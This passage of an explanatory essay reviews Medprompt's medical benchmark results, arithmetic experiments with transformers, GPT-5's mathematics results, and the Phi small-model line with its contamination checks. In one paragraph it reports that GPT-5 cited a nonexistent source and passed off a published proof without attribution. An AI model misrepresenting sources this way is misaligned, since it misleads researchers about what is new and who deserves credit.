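- **Shuffled choices.** GPT-4 answers each question five times with the options in different orders, and the most common answer wins. This reduces its tendency to favor certain positions.

The main rival was Google's Med-PaLM 2, a general model fine-tuned on medical questions. All scores are percentages of correct answers.

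| Benchmark | Med-PaLM 2 | GPT-4, simple prompt | GPT-4, Medprompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US licensing exam style) | 86.5 | 81.4 | 90.2 |
| PubMedQA | 81.8 | 75.2 | 82.0 |
| MedMCQA | 72.3 | 72.4 | 79.1 |
| Clinical knowledge | 88.7 | 86.4 | 95.8 |
| Medical genetics | 92.0 | 92.0 | 98.0 |
| Anatomy | 84.4 | 80.0 | 89.6 |
| Professional medicine | 95.2 | 93.8 | 95.2 |
| College biology | 95.8 | 95.1 | 97.9 |
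| College medicine | 83.2 | 76.9 | 89.0 |

Medprompt came first on eight benchmarks and tied for first on the ninth, although its lead on PubMedQA was one question out of 500. With a simple prompt, GPT-4 had trailed Med-PaLM 2 on seven of the nine. In a separate comparison on MedQA, without the other two techniques, GPT-4 scored 86.9% when prompted with reasoning it had written itself and 83.8% when prompted with examples by clinical experts.

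Medprompt leaves GPT-4's parameters unchanged, but it is not quite "prompting alone", because it draws on a training set of medical questions with known answers. The two systems also start from different general models, so the comparison cannot isolate the value of medical training. Medprompt's success outside medicine is better evidence of generality. On eight other sets of exam questions, including law, accounting and electrical engineering, it raised GPT-4's average by 7.3 points over a prompt with no examples, compared with 7.1 points on the medical sets.

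Nori and colleagues set aside a random fifth of each benchmark until the end to check that they had not fitted the prompts to the test. GPT-4 averaged 91.3% on these questions and 90.6% on the rest. This is good evidence against overfitting by the team but weak evidence against contamination, because GPT-4 could have seen both sets of questions during its original training. An earlier study with several of the same authors had found no sign of memorization, and GPT-4 had also done well on paywalled exam questions, but the team still could not rule out contamination. They also warned that multiple-choice exams don't capture the work of a doctor.

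Later evidence on specialist models is mixed. In tests with medical images, *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) found that specialists often did better on the type of image they had trained for. But general models given modest additional training frequently matched or beat specialists without it.

Arithmetic makes it easier to separate memory from method, because there are too many answers to memorize. *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* (Shen, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023), which lists Lee among its six authors, tested GPT-4 on multiplication with a plain prompt. GPT-4 was right 98% of the time for two-digit numbers, 59% for three-digit numbers, 5% for four-digit numbers and 0% for five-digit numbers. Its accuracy would not fall so quickly if it had learned the general rule and could apply it reliably.

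The team then trained a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 on 300,000 multiplication examples. In the ordinary format, it was also poor at four digits. They then changed the format in two ways. They added zeros to the front of the factors to make them all the same length, so each digit had a fixed position. They also reversed the product so the model could start with the last digit, which depends only on the last digits of the two factors, whereas the first digit depends on every carry. With both changes, the model was at least 99% accurate up to 12 digits and got 84% of 15-digit products right, without writing out any intermediate steps.

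There are nearly 10^24 pairs of 12-digit numbers, so the small model cannot have memorized its answers from 300,000 examples. GPT-4's failure at four digits therefore did not prove that this kind of network can't multiply. But the small model learned a narrower kind of rule than a child does. It did only one task, in a format that people had designed for it, and results were poor when the team tried 20 digits. In the paper's addition experiments, a model trained on numbers of up to 10 digits left out digits when the numbers were longer. Better formats extended its range to about 12 digits.

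### What models did in mathematics in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Members of the team told Scientific American that they used a general-purpose system rather than one built for mathematics. Olympiad problems are new each year, which makes direct memorization unlikely, but the people who set them know that they have solutions.

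Research is a better test. Lee is one of fourteen authors of the November 2025 report *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), though no section carries his name. It includes four new mathematical results and an experiment by Bubeck in convex optimization. The problem was to find the step sizes for which no step of gradient descent lowers the function more than the previous step did. The first version of a recent paper proved that this holds for step sizes up to 1/L, where L is a limit on how fast the function's slope changes, and that it can fail above 1.75/L. GPT-5 Pro read that version and proved it up to 1.5/L in under 18 minutes. The paper's human authors had already proved it up to 1.75/L in a second version. Bubeck thought most experts would need a few days to make GPT-5's improvement.

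The same report includes a cautionary example of GPT-5 apparently reproducing a published proof without identifying the source. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked it about a problem on error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. After several false arguments, one of which cited a nonexistent online answer, it produced an elegant correct proof. The two experts took the proof for new, but later learned that Noga Alon had published it nearly three years before.

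Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, wrote in the report that language models were just beginning to be useful as research collaborators. They saved him hours on small problems, but he did not think they were likely to produce the main idea for solving a difficult one. That judgment was fair in November 2025 but out of date within a year. By the autumn of 2026, ChatGPT had found most of the ideas in a proof of the KLS conjecture, and OpenAI had a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programs. Nobody had solved these problems before, so the models could not have copied the solutions, though they may well have relied on techniques from the literature, as mathematicians do.

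This settles much of the argument about memory for today's models, but it does not show that GPT-4 had the same ability in 2023. The arithmetic results suggest that GPT-4's reasoning was much less reliable.

### What counts as general intelligence?

Some of the disagreement was about the definition of AGI. The Times described it as a machine that can do anything the human brain can do. GPT-4 was nowhere near that, and "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" didn't claim it was. Under the 1994 definition that the paper used, the case is closer. GPT-4 showed some reasoning and abstraction across many subjects, but it planned badly and could not learn from experience in any lasting way. Planning and learning from experience are both part of that definition, so the paper's word "incomplete" refers to large gaps.

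Other critics raised more fundamental objections. OnMSFT reported that Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, doubted that the text such systems produce reflects human-like reasoning and understanding. Some researchers also argued that general intelligence requires familiarity with the physical world. Correct advice about stacking eggs is only weak evidence against their view, because a model can learn a good deal about eggs from text.

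Marcus has kept to his position as the models have improved. In *'Not on the Best Path'*, an interview with Leah Hoffmann about his book *Taming Silicon Valley*, he said that language models had reached a "point of diminishing returns". Their success in mathematics in 2026 counts heavily against that forecast. In December 2025 he called language models a dress rehearsal for AGI, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025). He thought AGI could bring the revolution that developers had promised, but that language models probably never would. This claim is about which technology will lead to AGI, so success in mathematics cannot refute it on its own.

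Bubeck, by contrast, treats mathematics as a key test on the way to AGI, as he and the optimization researcher Ernest Ryu explained on a podcast summarized by The Decoder. One difficulty with that test is that proofs are unusually easy to check, which helps in both training and judging a model. In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and expect rapid progress to continue, but they see a widening gap between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. If they are right, a model could prove famous theorems and still be a poor judge of which research is worth doing.

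## The Phi models and the claim that better data can replace scale

In the early 2020s, AI companies improved language models mostly by making them larger and training them on more text. Lee and his colleagues at Microsoft argued that better text could bring much of the same improvement. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model should learn from text that, like a good textbook, is clear, self-contained, instructive and balanced. A small model trained on such text could match much larger ones and would cost far less to train and run.

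Lee is one of 19 authors of that paper, one of six on its sequel about Phi-1.5, and one of 27 on the Phi-4 report. The author lists do not show how much of the work he did.

### The recipe for Phi-1

Phi-1 writes short programs in Python. It has 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. The team started with about 35 billion tokens (pieces of text) of public Python code, much of which teaches a beginner very little. Many files make no sense without other files, and others only set options. The team prepared its training data in three steps:

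1. GPT-4 rated about 100,000 code samples for their educational value. The team trained a small classifier to predict those ratings and used it to select about 6 billion tokens from the whole collection.
2. GPT-3.5 wrote just under 1 billion tokens of Python textbooks. A model that gets the same request many times tends to write nearly the same book, so the team varied the topic and the intended reader.
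3. GPT-3.5 also wrote about 880,000 exercises with solutions, or 180 million tokens. Each exercise describes a function, and the solution is the code for it.

Training made about eight passes over the first two data sets, for a total of slightly over 50 billion tokens. This took less than four days on eight Nvidia A100 chips, and fine-tuning on the exercises took another seven hours.

Phi-1 solved 50.6% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard test of writing short Python functions, and 55.5% of those in MBPP, a similar test. StarCoder, which has 15.5 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, scored 33.6% and 52.7%. GPT-4 scored 67% on HumanEval.

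Of the three steps, adding the exercises helped by far the most. In experiments with a smaller model of 350 million parameters, unfiltered code gave a HumanEval score of 12.2%. Filtering raised it to 17.7% with less training, adding the textbooks raised it to 20.1%, and the full recipe with exercises reached 45%. The textbooks added the least, although the paper is named after them. The exercises have the same form as the test questions, and they might have helped less without the earlier steps.

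### From 50 billion tokens to 10 trillion

The later models applied the idea to general language and reasoning.

| Model | Date | Parameters | Tokens seen in training | A telling score | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1 | June 2023 | 1.3 billion | 50 billion | HumanEval (coding): 50.6% | StarCoder: 33.6% |
| Phi-1.5 | September 2023 | 1.3 billion | 150 billion | GSM8K (school arithmetic): 40.2% | Llama 2 7B: 14.6% |
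| Phi-3-mini | April 2024 | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | MMLU (academic knowledge): 68.8% | GPT-3.5: 71.4% |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 14 billion | about 10 trillion | MATH (contest problems): 80.4% | GPT-4o: 74.6% |

To train Phi-1.5, Li, Bubeck and colleagues generated about 20 billion tokens of new textbook-like text on 20,000 topics, including science and daily life (*Textbooks Are All You Need II*, 2023). They also trained a model of the same size on filtered web text and code, with no synthetic data. That model scored below 3% on GSM8K, while Phi-1.5 scored 40.2% by writing code to solve the problems. Phi-1.5 clearly learned something from the synthetic text that the other model did not learn from web text. The synthetic text was less useful for broad knowledge, and Phi-1.5 scored 37.6% on MMLU, compared with 45.3% for Llama 2 7B.

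The team also hoped that avoiding web text would make a model's output less toxic. The researchers wrote 86 prompts to provoke bad answers, and Phi-1.5 failed on 34 of them, Falcon-7B on 50 and Llama 2 7B on 54. The researchers also graded the answers, so this is only modest evidence.

Phi-3 went back to using large amounts of web text. According to *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024), the small version was trained first mostly on filtered web pages, then on a mixture of synthetic text and more strictly filtered pages. The filter removed details that would take up too much of a small model's limited capacity, such as the result of one soccer match. A compressed version occupied about 1.8 gigabytes and ran on an iPhone 14 without an internet connection.

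Synthetic text made up 40% of the tokens in Phi-4's main training. In *Phi-4 Technical Report*, Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) argue that synthetic text is preferable for teaching reasoning because its solutions can put the steps in an order the model can follow. A person who writes up a math solution may put the answer first, even though they found it last. A language model writes in order, so to reproduce that solution it would have to give the answer before doing any of the work.

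The team based this text on passages from web pages, books and code, and had a model criticize and revise its own drafts. The team also generated several answers to each practice question. It dropped the question if all the answers agreed, which suggested it was too easy, or if they were completely inconsistent, which suggested it was too hard or unclear.

Phi-4 was trained on about 200 times as many tokens as Phi-1 and has about 11 times as many parameters. Training computation grows roughly with the product of the two, so it rose about 2,000-fold in 18 months. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) gives Phi-4's training time as 21 days on 1,920 H100 chips, while Phi-1 was trained on eight chips of an older, slower type. Better data did not replace scale within the Phi series, so it is more defensible to claim that better data makes a model stronger for its size.

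The scores in the table are out of date. OpenAI has released several generations of models since GPT-4o, so Phi-4's lead over GPT-4o in December 2024 does not show how small models compare with the best ones in late 2026.

### Did the models train for the tests?

As with GPT-4's exam scores, the Phi models' high scores could come from test questions, or close copies of them, in the training data. Gunasekar and colleagues looked for 13-word sequences that appeared in both Phi-1's exercises and HumanEval. They found matches for four questions, all coincidental.

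Such a search misses paraphrases, so they also compared the meaning and structure of the programs. They deleted the exercises most like the test questions, up to 354,000 of the 880,000, and retrained the model. Its score fell to 45.1%, still above the 41.5% that StarCoder reached with a better prompt.

Phi-1's whole lead over StarCoder came from questions that resembled its exercises. Under the narrowest definition of similarity, 71 test questions had a close match among the exercises and 93 did not. Phi-1 solved 82% of the questions with a close match, compared with StarCoder's 58%, but only 27% of the others, compared with StarCoder's 29%. The model retrained without the close matches solved 32% of those 93 questions, only three more questions than StarCoder.

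A separate group also wrote 50 deliberately unusual problems without seeing the exercises, and GPT-4 graded the models' solutions. Phi-1 scored 52% and StarCoder 51%. The paper calls Phi-1's result "significantly higher", but a one-point difference on 50 problems is too small to support that. Phi-1 has one-twelfth of StarCoder's parameters, though, so even a tie supports the claim that a small model can match a larger one on a narrow task.

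The best-known outside test of the Phi models is *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024). The researchers hired people to write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from language models. Human solvers found the new problems no harder, completing an average of 4.4 in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 of the old ones. A model that scores much lower on the new problems was therefore probably fitted too closely to the old ones.

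| Model | Parameters | GSM8K | New problems | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 32.4% | 27.4% | 5.1 |
| Phi-2 | 2.7 billion | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 78.8% | 74.8% | 4.0 |
| Phi-3-medium | 14 billion | 87.4% | 85.4% | 2.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 14.1% | 11.6% | 2.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 billion | 39.1% | 36.4% | 2.7 |
| Gemma 7B | 7 billion | 51.9% | 47.6% | 4.3 |
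| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 8 billion | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 |

*The drops use unrounded scores. Phi-1.5's GSM8K score differs from Microsoft's because the two teams tested it differently.*

Zhang and colleagues concluded that the Phi and Mistral families were systematically overfitted. Their scores did drop on the new problems, but by too little to explain the Phi models' advantage. Phi-2 still beat Mistral 7B by 14 points on those problems with less than half the parameters, and it scored about the same as Llama 2 70B, which is more than 25 times its size. Llama 3 8B Instruct, which is not cited as evidence that textbook data can replace scale, fell by as much as Phi-2.

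Overfitting can also have causes other than leaked questions. Developers may collect training data that resembles a test, or pick the version of a model that scores best on it. The new problems cannot fully rule out these causes because they copy the style of the old ones, so a model trained on many school word problems would do well on both sets.

For Phi-4, Abdin and colleagues removed training text that shared distinctive runs of 7 or 13 words with any of about 20 benchmarks. They acknowledged that this method can miss rephrased questions. They had a better check in the November 2024 AMC 10 and AMC 12, contests from which American students advance toward the Math Olympiad, because these tests did not exist when they collected the data. Phi-4 averaged above 89 points out of 150, as did two other candidate versions. It outscored much larger models, including leading ones, though not the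 newer models that reason at length before answering.

The team had seen the other two versions' contest scores before making its final choice, but says it chose on other grounds. All three versions scored so high that the choice could hardly have mattered. Leaked questions can't explain the scores, which are good evidence of real skill at this kind of mathematics but don't show that the skill is general. Phi-4 scored 63.0% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, while Qwen 2.5 14B, a model of the same size, scored 78.7%.

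### Weak recall of facts

A model needs capacity to store facts, and better training data does not seem to reduce that need much. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, Phi-3-mini scored 64.0% and GPT-3.5 scored 85.8%, although the two were close on MMLU. The *Phi-3 Technical Report* attributes the gap to Phi-3-mini's limited capacity and suggests giving it a search engine.

Phi-4 did even worse on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, scoring 3.0 to GPT-4o's 39.4. This was partly because the team had trained Phi-4 to decline questions it was likely to get wrong. The test's scoring formula gives little credit for declining, and Phi-4 scored higher before that training. But the model is still weak on obscure facts, and it sometimes invents a biography when asked about a plausible name.

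The team's experiments show that textbook-style data can make the problem worse. It trained a 13-billion-parameter model on synthetic text alone and compared it with Phi-3-medium, which was also trained on web data. The new model scored 12.1 points higher on HumanEval and 4.9 higher on MATH, but 14.8 lower on TriviaQA. When rewritten web pages made up half of the data, the TriviaQA gap shrank to 7.7 points. The team therefore kept ordinary web text in the final mixture, where it made up 15% of the tokens.

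### Better data or a stronger teacher?

The main dispute is about why synthetic text works. It may be clearer than web text, in which case the gain comes from data quality. Or the small model may be learning abilities from the larger model that wrote the text, a process called distillation. If distillation explains most of the gain, the Phi method does not remove the need for scale, because someone must first build the large model.

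Abdin and colleagues accept this description of the earlier Phi models, which they say largely distilled GPT-4. They argue that Phi-4 went beyond distillation because it outscored its teacher model, GPT-4o, on MATH and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Phi-4 scored 56.1% on GPQA, compared with 50.6% for GPT-4o.

A model trained on another model's output can outperform that model if someone corrects its mistakes. The Phi-4 team ran generated code against tests and, for many questions, used the most common of several generated answers. It also collected tens of millions of human-written problems from websites and other sources, and found that such questions were substantially more useful than synthetic ones.

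Part of the improvement came after the main training. The team used a method called pivotal token search to find single tokens in an answer that sharply raise or lower the chance of reaching the correct result, then trained Phi-4 to prefer the helpful ones. Phi-4 scored 47.3% on GPQA before this step, below GPT-4o, and 53.6% after it. A second round, in which GPT-4o judged which answers were better, raised the score to 56.1%. On MATH, Phi-4 was already ahead of GPT-4o before either round. "Beyond distillation" therefore fairly describes the whole process, but the GPQA result does not show that textbook-like data alone was enough.

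Kang, Ardalani and colleagues later trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). They compared ordinary web text with rephrased web pages and new textbooks modeled on Phi's, both written by a 7-billion-parameter model. Training on textbooks alone gave clearly worse results than training on web text. A mixture with one-third textbooks did better than web text after about 20 billion tokens, but its advantage seemed to shrink as models grew. The best mixture was one-third rephrased pages and two-thirds ordinary ones. With a large data budget, it reached the same performance as web text alone 5 to 10 times faster.

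This is strong evidence against training only on textbooks, but not a direct test of the Phi models. Kang and colleagues measured how well each model predicted ordinary English and left out code and mathematics, where Phi's gains were largest. They also generated their textbooks with a much weaker model than GPT-4.

When a model rephrases web pages into training text, using a stronger writer improves the text only up to a point. If distillation were the main source of the gains, stronger writers should keep producing better text. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compared writers from 270 million to 27 billion parameters and found little benefit above 1 billion. In one comparison, the 1-billion-parameter writer did slightly better than the largest. The pattern held for students of up to 6.2 billion parameters, so a 1-billion-parameter writer was good enough even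 for students larger than itself.

*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) found that models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters each improved at answering questions about a small collection of text after training on their own rephrasings of it. No stronger teacher model was involved, so the gain must have come from the new presentation of the same material.

These results show that data quality has a real effect, but they mostly concern rephrasing, where the facts and arguments are already in the source. The model that writes a new textbook has to supply much of the content, so distillation probably matters more for Phi's textbooks and exercises. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) argues that textbook-style data is more useful in the middle stage of training when it is organized at the level of whole books.

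One could test the Phi recipe directly by having models of different strengths write the same textbooks and exercises, then training identical student models on each set. Microsoft released Phi-1 but, for proprietary reasons, withheld some details of how it generated the data, so outsiders can only approximate that experiment.
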